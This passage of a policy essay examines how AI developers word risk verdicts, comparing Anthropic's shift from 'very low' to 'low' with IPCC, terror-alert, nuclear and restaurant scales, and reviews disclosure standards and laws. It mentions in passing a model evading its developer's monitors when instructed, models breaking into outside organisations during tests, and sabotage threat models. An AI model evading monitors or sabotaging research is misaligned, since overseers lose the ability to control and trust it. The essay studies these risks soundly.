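| What it believes | The chance of catastrophe is 1%, and it is confident of this | It is 90% sure that the chance is 0.1%; if its argument is wrong, the chance is 9% |
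| Expected chance | 1% | 0.99% |
| Most useful next step | Better safeguards | A check of the argument |

An outside review that confirmed Company B's argument would cut its figure by nine-tenths. The same review would do nothing for Company A, which already knows what its problem is. In August Anthropic looked more like Company B, though its verdict alone could have come from either. (Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an external review of a Risk Report and had not asked for one of this report.)

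Using one word for both the risk and the company's confidence in its estimate also gives companies a reason not to look for gaps in their monitoring. A company that searches its records and finds gaps becomes less confident and reports "low", while a rival that never searched can keep reporting "very low".

Anthropic has reported a risk level and its uncertainty separately before. In February it rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, does this routinely. It uses one scale for how likely an outcome is and another for confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. An IPCC author can therefore lower the confidence in a finding without changing the finding.

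### What changed while the word stayed the same

Anthropic had reported a rise in misalignment risk before August without changing the main word of its verdict. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first in the sequence and served as a practice run for later obligations. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, between the two Risk Reports.

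| Date | Models | Verdict on misalignment or sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those deployed as of summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Current models, including the internal Model 2 | "low" |

In April, Anthropic thought the risk had gone up but still called it "very low". Someone who followed only the verdicts would have seen no change for ten months and then a sudden one.

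Anthropic was also measuring somewhat different things. The February threat model included "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, and the April and August versions excluded honest mistakes. The April assessment left out two of the eight pathways, sabotage inside other AI developers and inside governments, because Mythos Preview was not on general release. Anthropic also changed its method for that assessment and judged separately how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt was to succeed. Excluding mistakes should, if anything, have lowered the August verdict, so the rise since February may be slightly larger than the change in wording suggests.

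The August verdict for automated research was also "low", with less confidence than before, according to thezvi. In February it had been "very low". METR thought Anthropic had not adequately supported the February verdict, and pointed to significant problems with the argument's analytical rigour and with how Anthropic interpreted its results on model use. This gave outsiders a reason to trust that "very low" less than the others, although the wording was the same. It doesn't show that the risk was higher, because a poorly supported verdict can still be correct.

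Anthropic does not always keep to its own distinction between "very low" and "low". A table in its February summary rated three of four risks "very low". Directly beneath the table, Anthropic wrote that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models", so a journalist could accurately quote either grade for those three risks.

### Two corrections

In August Anthropic also revised its February rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. It had rated the risk "Very low but not negligible", but now judges that the risk its models posed in February was "low", because it has since learned that its classifiers were not running on contractors' conversations. This was still the case when Anthropic wrote the February report, and it later admitted that in that report it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

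The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the unprotected models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers covered by the CB-1 threshold. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so Anthropic had to review the raw transcripts to find out what had happened.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

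That is good evidence about the 62 and weaker evidence about the 378 in the red-teaming group. Staff found nothing concerning in a random 30 of the 378, but that result is statistically compatible with about 35 concerning transcripts in the whole group. Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. An attacker's questions would have been hardest to spot in this group, and staff did not read most of it. However, most of the conversations were short, and Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

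Anthropic says it raised the verdict because the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". As with misalignment, the company had lost some confidence in its own defences. Raising the verdict was reasonable, because a gap can be dangerous even if no attacker uses it, and the February verdict had assumed protection that was partly missing.

The other correction went in the opposite direction. In June 2026 Anthropic changed a verdict in the summary of its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the document. Its judgement of the risk had not changed, but anyone who relied on the summary saw the risk drop by one grade, a change as large as the rise that most outlets led with in August.

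Anthropic sometimes corrects the evidence without changing its verdict. Three days after publishing the April update, it clarified that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. The verdict stayed at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers can therefore better judge how firm a verdict is by checking the changelog as well as the summary. The successor to the August report is due by mid-February 2027 under Anthropic's six-month limit.

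### What writers mean and what readers hear

Intelligence analysts had this problem long before AI developers did. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, wrote that he and his colleagues had reported in 1951 that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official took this to mean odds well below even, while Kent had in mind about 65%. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

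They had agreed on a phrase but not on an estimate, and nothing in the finished document showed this. The senior staff who argued over Anthropic's verdict may likewise have disagreed about how high the risk was, or they may all have had the same figure in mind and disagreed about what to call it.

Kent wanted analysts to attach fixed probability ranges to their words. "Almost certainly not", for instance, would mean about 7%, give or take 5 points. The IPCC later adopted a similar scale, on which "unlikely" means a probability of at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

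A published scale helps writers more than readers. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 people to read sentences from IPCC reports and put numbers on the probability words. Their answers differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions, even when they could see those definitions. Budescu and colleagues later ran a larger version with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Readers tended to give numbers too close to 50%, so they took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range was printed next to the word.

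These experiments probably understate the problem for verdicts on AI risk. The participants interpreted words that had official definitions, whereas thezvi doubts that any strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium" risk. "Low risk" is also vaguer than "unlikely", because it combines the probability of an event with the amount of harm. The experiments don't show which way readers would misread such a phrase. Some might take "very low" to mean a few per cent and be alarmed, and others might take it to mean "nothing to worry about".

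The IPCC's likelihood scale is too coarse for developers to use unchanged for catastrophic risks. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers both a 1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance. For a disaster that could kill millions of people, almost all the differences in probability that matter to policy fall within that category.

### Compared with rivals, or in total

Even when a developer defines "low" well, policymakers need to know what the risk is compared with. Anthropic reports both the marginal risk that its own systems add and the absolute risk, which it defined in February as the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

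Five companies with equally capable models might together create a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. If any one of them shut down, the chance would still be 1%, because attackers could use another company's model. Each company could therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, and no company's report would account for the 1% risk they create together.

Suppose one of them builds much better safeguards, and the chance would fall to 0.2% if the others copied them. By Anthropic's definitions, this company's marginal risk is zero and its absolute risk is 0.2%, but the public still faces a 1% risk. Legislators need the 1% figure most, and a single developer would struggle to provide it because it depends on the rivals' safeguards.

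The comparison with rivals matters most for misuse, because attackers can switch to a rival's model. It matters less for the risk of a model sabotaging research inside Anthropic, because a rival's model would not have caused that damage.

Marginal risk also looks smaller if the company treats its rivals' progress as given. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges in the August report that its work speeds up other developers. Some train their models on Claude's answers without permission or use Claude in their AI research. Anthropic's research ideas also spread, and its commercial success attracts investment to the field. A model that Anthropic releases this year can therefore help rivals catch up, and their stronger models will make Anthropic's marginal risk look smaller next year.

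### Whether to publish numbers

Rating risks in words can also put them in the wrong order. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with grades of probability on one side and severity on the other. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed such grids mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Cox also found that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

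Suppose "low" probability means below 1% a year and "medium" means 1% or more. One hazard has a 0.9% chance of killing 10 million people each year, and another has a 1.1% chance of killing 1 million. If both count as "catastrophic", the second gets the worse rating, although the first has about eight times the expected deaths (90,000 against 11,000). Cox found that risk matrices do worst when the more severe events are the less frequent ones, as is probably true of AI risks. Anyone who ranks the threats Anthropic assesses by their verdicts makes the same kind of comparison, even though Anthropic doesn't publish a matrix.

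According to thezvi, Anthropic did give numbers for novel biological weapons in August. The company put the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to make such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. It places an overall figure of 1 in 50 per decade at the high end and mentions estimates as low as 1 in 20,000.

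Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall figures are ten times higher at both ends, so it seems to have assumed about ten groups. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, and a reader couldn't tell that from a word like "unlikely".

Numbers also let readers estimate expected damage. Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage per year, and it thinks a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much harm as COVID-19. If the first figure is a cautious $100 billion and the weapon does ten times the harm, the high estimate of 0.2% a year implies about $200 billion of expected damage a year, and the low estimate about $500 million. These figures cover the whole threat, not just what Claude adds to it. Even so, a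 finance ministry would respond very differently to $200 billion than to $500 million.

Numerical estimates also let critics be more precise. thezvi objects that a 1% to 10% chance of an attempt is too low if the groups include large states. Replacing the 10% with 50% raises the high estimate from about 1 in 50 to about 1 in 10. If Anthropic had written only "unlikely", he could have replied that it was not so unlikely, and neither side would have learned where they disagreed.

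There are serious arguments against stating risk as a number. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so the inputs are guesses, and multiplying them makes the result look like a measurement. Multiplying three modest probabilities also produces a much smaller one, which can make a danger seem remote even if nobody knows the individual figures well. People can easily quote a number like "0.2% a year" without its range. The company also may not have an agreed number to give. Anthropic wrote of the impact of automated research that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood", so a single figure would misrepresent what its staff believe.

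Most of these objections apply much less to ranges than to single figures. A range such as "between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50" is very unlikely to give a false impression of precision. Choosing a word doesn't remove the guesswork either, because Kent's colleagues each had a number in mind when they agreed on "serious possibility". A company without a consensus could publish the spread of its senior staff's estimates, which would have been more informative about the August misalignment verdict than either "low" or "very low".

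The experiments by Budescu and colleagues support giving the word and the range together. Anthropic could do that for misalignment, using a figure that only it can supply, and report its confidence separately. For example, it could write, "Our argument supports 'very low', by which we mean a yearly chance below [figure]. We report 'low' because recent incidents have made us less sure that our monitoring would catch a misaligned model."

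## How much detail to publish

A developer that rates a risk "low" could add a range and a statement of confidence in one more sentence. Deciding how much more to publish is harder, because longer reports give readers more information but fewer people finish them.

An aide can quickly understand a one-word label like "Critical" and repeat it accurately in a meeting. A rule can depend on the label, as OpenAI's rule about halting development does. Outsiders can also spot a broken promise more easily, because they only have to check whether the company applied the label and then did what its framework requires.

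Publishing only a risk label can hide how close a model came to the threshold. Suppose a company labels any model that scores 60 or more on a test, and each score has a margin of error of 5 points at 95% confidence. Its last three models scored 31, 58 and 62, so only the last has a label. Someone who sees only the labels will group the model that scored 58 with the one that scored 31, although the test can't reliably separate 58 from 62. They also won't know whether the safeguards were on during the test, or whether the staff agreed about the result.

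The company has a good reason to prefer a score of 58 to 62, because the lower score lets it avoid the expense of stronger safeguards and perhaps a delayed release. It can lower the score honestly, by training the model differently, or dishonestly, by giving its testers a smaller budget. The rise from 31 to 58 matters far more to anyone preparing for the next model, but it doesn't change the label.

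A long report can keep the detail that a short risk rating leaves out. thezvi was sceptical of Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports at first but changed his mind because the company disclosed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* summarises Anthropic's February argument and then says where it failed. That would not have been possible from the words "very low" alone, though METR also had some non-public material.

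The August 2026 report has 186 pages, which take more than six hours to read at two minutes a page, and a new report comes out at least twice a year. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's post on the forum LessWrong, was written to explain the report to others, but it goes into only one of the three threat models. Most coverage led with the one-word verdict rather than the months without classifiers.

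A long report can also leave out the useful detail. After Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests, the company assured the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) that its production safeguards would have prevented the break-ins. He replied that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate the claim while the company withheld the logs. A longer explanation without the logs would not have met that objection.

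### Three public scales with a track record

Governments have long summarised complicated dangers as a colour, a number or a letter, and some of these scales have been in use long enough for their problems to be clear.

The United States introduced five coloured threat levels for terrorism in March 2002, from green to red. The government never used the two lowest levels. It raised the national level to orange several times in the first two years, usually without telling people much about the threat or what to do differently. It used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there broke up a plot to blow up airliners. Air travel then stayed at orange until the system ended. A task force that reviewed the colours for the Department of Homeland Security in 2009 found that many people ignored them and some no longer trusted them.

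In April 2011 the department switched to written alerts. Each one describes the threat as far as secrecy allows, advises people what to do, and expires on a stated date unless the department extends it. But the threshold for an alert was so high that the department issued none in more than four years. In December 2015 it added a lower tier, the "bulletin", for more general warnings.

OpenAI has run into both problems. It has kept its precautionary biology label on one flagship model after another, much as the US terror alert for air travel stayed at orange. An expiry date on the label would help. OpenAI has also had no label for a model approaching High since it dropped "low" and "medium", and adding a lower tier would help with that.

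The comparison fails because different parties have to act. The American government was asking the public to be vigilant about something people could not see. When OpenAI labels a model High, OpenAI has to add the safeguards, and they work whether or not anyone outside the company is paying attention. The label can therefore be useful even if the public has learned to ignore it.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs up to 7, a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7, because that level starts at the equivalent of a few tens of thousands of terabecquerels of radioactive iodine and has no upper limit. Japanese authorities estimated in April 2011 that Fukushima had released 370,000 to 630,000 terabecquerels on this measure, between a fourteenth and an eighth of Chernobyl's 5.2 million.

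The "Critical" risk level has no upper limit. If a successor to Astra completed the same browser attack in ten minutes instead of 29 hours, it would get the same label, and a legislator who followed only the labels would see no change.

Japan's regulators raised Fukushima's rating on the International Nuclear Event Scale from 5 to 7 within four weeks, mainly because they had better estimates of how much radioactive material had already escaped. People who saw only the number could easily think the accident had got worse. Anthropic's change in risk level from "very low" to "low" caused the same confusion about whether the danger had grown or the estimate had been revised.

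In *Physics Today* in 2011, the geophysicist David Smythe suggested replacing the seven levels of the nuclear accident scale with an open-ended scale calculated from the amount of radioactivity released. AI developers can't copy that because they have no unit comparable to the terabecquerel, which measures radioactivity. National authorities also assign nuclear ratings after an accident, whereas AI developers rate harm that might happen, using their own tests of their own products.

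Restaurants in Los Angeles County have displayed letter grades for hygiene since 1998. An inspection score of 90 or more out of 100 earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that scores rose after restaurants began posting grades, that customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. For years this was a standard example of simple disclosure working well.

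The health result has not held up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so admissions there were likely to fall anyway. When they applied the same method to southern counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same fall in admissions.

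The grades did change behavior around the cut-off. Scores clustered at 90, the lowest mark that earns an A, and just above it. Some of those kitchens had probably become cleaner, and some inspectors had probably been lenient with restaurants that deserved an 88.

A frontier developer can more easily get a result on the favorable side of a threshold than any restaurant can, because it sets the threshold, chooses the test and scores the result. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic have both applied precautionary labels to models that they could have argued were below the threshold, and a company that cared only about staying below it would not do that. Restaurant grades also depend on customers being able to eat elsewhere. The people most at risk from an AI model are mostly not its customers, and some customers may want the model with the most alarming label because it is probably the most capable.

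### What a detailed report should contain

If a developer publishes the detail, readers need a way to tell whether the important parts are there. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability. It has 28 criteria in six groups, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society.

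| Group | Criteria | What a reader should be able to find |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would rule an ability in or out, and a sample question |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the form of the answers, and who or what graded them |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards that were on, and the tools and budget |
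| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human comparison group were and how they did, or why there was no such group |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, a forecast, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

For each criterion, a grader gives no points, half a point if the document meets the minimum requirement, or 1 point if it also includes the further details. The grader repeats this for each test in the document, except that the interpretation criteria can apply once to the whole set. Some criteria are alternatives, so no test is graded on all 28. For instance, a multiple-choice test with a human comparison group is graded on 20, because the document doesn't need to describe graders or explain a missing baseline.

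McCaslin and colleagues think any document that scores less than full marks gives outsiders too little detail to scrutinise the tests independently. They included half points to recognise partial efforts made in good faith.

One criterion covers answer formats and scoring. A developer earns half a point for describing the kind of answer the test requires. To earn the full point, it must also flag any scoring details readers would not expect, and disclose and justify any changes it made to a test someone else designed.

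OpenAI's 2025 system card for its o3 model includes a version of ProtocolQA, a published test about laboratory procedures. OpenAI changed the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and explained that this made the test harder and more realistic. Because the card gives the format, the change and the reason for it, it earns at least half a point and probably the full point, provided that OpenAI left out no surprising detail of the scoring.

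That disclosure takes one sentence, but readers need it to compare scores. A model that guesses among four options will be right about 25% of the time, while one that has to write out the answer will almost never be right by luck. Someone who compared o3's score with another model's multiple-choice score, without knowing the format had changed, could easily conclude that the weaker model was more capable.

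Other criteria cover information that a label leaves out. The developer shows how far a model is from a threshold by stating which scores would matter and predicting when a model in the same family might cross it. It shows uncertainty by giving intervals and the number of runs, and by reporting any notable disagreement among its staff. It also has to disclose how much refusals affected a result. The score on Astra's test of hands-on biology depends so heavily on how refusals are counted that this disclosure is more useful than the percentage itself.

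The reporting template is three pages long, and when McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own examples, they found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Reporting this information therefore doesn't require 186 pages. A Risk Report is long partly because Anthropic also has to make arguments about attackers, safeguards and its own working practices, which the checklist doesn't cover.

STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it perfectly and get full marks. OpenAI's retired protein test, with its leaked hint, could have scored well if OpenAI had documented everything else. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. People will be tempted to anyway, because "92% on STREAM" sounds like a safety rating and would be much easier to quote than a system card.

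It is too early to say whether developers would respond to STREAM scoring by reporting more or by writing to score well, because nobody appears to have published scores for named companies' system cards yet. While drafting the standard, McCaslin and colleagues tried the scoring on several existing cards, but the scorecard they published is an invented example. They also had five people score two recent cards to see whether the wording was clear enough for different graders to agree.

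### A short document on top of a long one

STREAM is useful to a specialist who will read the whole card but is of little use to an official who has only ten minutes. The obvious compromise is layered disclosure, in which the developer publishes a short statement for everyone, followed by the full evidence for anyone who wants to check it.

If a company doesn't summarize its risk report, journalists will. Axios did this rather well for Anthropic's August report. Its one-sentence summary gave both the level and the direction of risk by saying that the risks of the most serious harms were still low, but not as low as last time. In February, Anthropic had written its own executive summary, which ran about five pages and came before the main argument.

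OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra is shorter still, at seven numbered points and under 1,000 words. It opens with the Critical label, explains in a sentence what Astra can do, and closes with a link to the full system card. The longest point covers Astra's ability to evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instruct it to, which is bad news that OpenAI could have left for specialists to find in the card.

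OpenAI's other choices are less reassuring. It treats Astra as High in biology, but the overview doesn't mention biology. It described the model as "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries" but left out the supply-chain attacks in AISI's early results, which are in the system card. Four of the seven points are mainly about Astra's improvements over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model can improve in all four ways and still be dangerous.

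Two layers can also contradict each other. This happened in a system card that Anthropic had to correct in June 2026, and many readers will have seen only the wrong verdict.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) proposed reducing both problems by generating the short and long versions from the same record. Their software collects test results from public sources and displays them in two modes. In research mode, a specialist sees the exact settings and a list of the missing ones. In the default summary mode, a missing setting appears as a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Each test's summary also has fixed fields for what the test measures, its main caveat, and its intended use. Reuel and colleagues deliberately assign no letter grades or pass marks.

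Readers can also trace each score to its source. If someone claims that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on a mathematics test called MATH, readers can find the organisation that compiled the result, the version of the test, the subset of advanced problems and the scoring rule. They may find that a broad claim about mathematics depends on one narrow set of questions.

Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one party had reported a score. Both the developer and an outsider had published results for 180 pairings. In those cases, the developers supplied none of the basic settings, while the outsiders supplied about 17%.

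They also report that the typical test had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in, which probably makes the documentation look worse than it is. Many of those fields come from a separate collection of automatically generated descriptions, which covers only 211 of the 635 tests. Some of the missing information may be in documents the software did not read.

The policy staff Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical results. Feedback on the cards was generally positive, but the researchers have not yet tested systematically whether the cards help officials understand results better. The cards also describe individual tests, most of them ordinary benchmarks, and can't replace a developer's overall judgement about attackers and safeguards.

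The fixed fields would still be worth borrowing. If every safety overview had been required to give the label in each risk area, whether the label was precautionary, and the most worrying result from an outside tester, Astra's biology label and AISI's early results would both have been on the first page. A company could still play down a result, but readers would easily notice if it left a field empty.

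### Common tiers and limits on risk

OpenAI's risk labels can't be compared with Anthropic's, however good their overviews are. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) argues for a common scale, based on an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It defines a risk tier as a category of expected harm with precautions attached in advance. The tiers could be "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable".

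Much of their case concerns the combined risk from all companies. The public bears all of it, while each company manages only its own part, and a government can't add up labels that measure different things. Caputo and colleagues also think that governments and public deliberation should settle how much risk is acceptable. The companies would still do much of the measuring because they know the technology best.

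They would define the tiers with numbers where possible, such as an X% chance of Y harm. Cybersecurity is a good candidate because organisations already report many attacks, and small harms from AI will probably appear before large ones. Some risks, which may include loss of control over AI systems, are too uncertain for useful numbers. For those they would use detailed scenarios, and capability thresholds only if scenarios also fail.

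They also partly address the problem of the company whose model scores 58. Each tier should include a safety buffer wide enough to cover the measurement error, with wider buffers in the higher tiers. In the invented case, with a margin of 5 points, the company would have to treat any score of 55 or more as over the threshold, so it would aim for 54. But if the errors follow a normal curve, a model that scores 54 has only about a 1% chance of really being at 60 or above, compared with about 22% for one that scores 58.

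A common scale also has drawbacks. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of company frameworks has allowed experimentation, and they offer only groundwork for a standard. If governments fixed the tiers too early, all developers would use the same mistaken definition and have a reason to get their models rated just below the same threshold.

The idea behind these tiers is a limit on risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from the British nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. An AI company could set similar limits for biological attacks or for sabotage by its models.

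A risk limit that uses the same unit for every danger lets a company see whether it is being strict about biological risks and lax about hacking. The company also has to set the limit before estimating the risk, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

A company that must keep its estimated risk below 1 in 10,000 may then be tempted to adjust its assumptions until the estimate is low enough, since there is almost no record of past incidents to constrain it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates and that companies bring in outside assessors. They also suggest splitting up the work, so that one person estimates the chance that attackers acquire a biological agent and another estimates the chance that they release it. Someone who sees only one step will find it harder to steer the final estimate.

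They don't think the estimates are good enough yet for deciding whether a company should release a model. For now, they recommend that companies keep using capability thresholds for that decision and use a limit on risk to help set those thresholds.

A limit also means little unless readers know what it covers. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same overall.

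The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a government would accept a combined 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year from five developers, each posing two separate threats. It could then allow about 1 in 10,000 for each threat at each developer. If it gave every developer a limit of 1 in 1,000 per threat, all five could comply and the total would be about 1 in 100, ten times what the government meant to accept. This assumes that the risks can be added together. For misuse, where an attacker can choose any of the five models, the total could be lower.

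Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. But a company accepts some level of risk whenever it sets a threshold for how capable a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards. If the company publishes the threshold without that level of risk, legislators can't tell whether they would have accepted it too.

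## What must be reported, what is withheld and who can check

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring AI companies to disclose more than they volunteer. The American laws mostly give outsiders a summary that the company writes. The EU law gives one regulator confidential access to much of the underlying evidence.

### What the laws require

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States and a milder successor to a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

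These large developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the report summarises the model's capabilities, its intended uses, the results of risk assessments, any third-party evaluations and the steps taken to reduce risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of single incident. A company can therefore leave out smaller dangers.

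California also receives some information in confidence. According to the bill digest published by CalMatters, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. This duty matters for models such as Anthropic's Model 2, which the company doesn't have to describe in a transparency report because it keeps the model for its own use.

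SB 53 doesn't require a risk label or the evidence behind one. A company could write that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, found that the model fell below the company's threshold, and used one outside evaluator. An official who read this would not know how long the testers had or how close the result was to the threshold.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will have to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. That seems right for wrong but plausible statements, since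 a summary rarely contains enough detail for a reader to find the error.

In the findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day also pose significant catastrophic risk, so they expected to need more laws.

The EU requires much more detail. Its AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, and a developer can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

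Under the Code, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the European market. If it is acting in good faith, it can send a shorter interim report and take up to 15 more working days to submit the full one. The developer must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It must also describe its evaluations and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more.

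A sample of five runs will probably reveal a common problem but not a rare one. If a model refused to answer in 30% of runs, the chance that at least one of the five shows a refusal is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If it cheated in 2% of runs, the chance that at least one shows cheating is about 10%.

The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The Code calls for a public summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. An American legislator may therefore know much less about an American company's model than an AI Office official does.

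The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against these developers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper (2026) considers the scope and substance of the three state laws very similar, apart from the audits in Illinois. Developers in New York will also have to publish a framework and transparency reports, and send state officials assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. But New York's law does not protect whistleblowers,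 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, is the only one of the three that requires an outside audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, adds in a summary for its customers that the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted version of the audit report must be published within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the report.

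Law firms describe the scope of this audit slightly differently. Skadden writes that it covers compliance with the Act's obligations and the company's internal controls for meeting them, while Wilson Sonsini refers to the Act's requirements for safety frameworks. On either reading, the auditor checks whether the company met its obligations. If a framework promises ten hours of expert testing before each release, the auditor can confirm from the company's records that the testing took place, but that doesn't establish that ten hours were enough to find anything. An undemanding framework also makes the audit easier to pass.

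According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a company can put the basic information about a model in its system card, so the Illinois Act doesn't require a new kind of public document. The Act encourages disclosures that match industry best practice but does not require them, so developers don't have to meet a standard such as STREAM.

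| | What the public gets | What officials get | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Framework; transparency report by release | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months; incidents within 15 days | Summaries and results |
| EU, enforceable since August 2026 | A summary, where necessary | Model Report by release | Reasoning, test details and samples |
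| New York, from January 2027 | Framework; transparency report | Risk assessments; incidents within 72 hours | Summaries and results |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Framework; transparency report; redacted audit report from 2028 | Risk assessments; incidents within 72 hours; audit report from 2028 | Summaries and results, with an audit of compliance |

None of the four requires companies to use a shared label. The EU's Code requires companies to define risk tiers, but each company defines its own.

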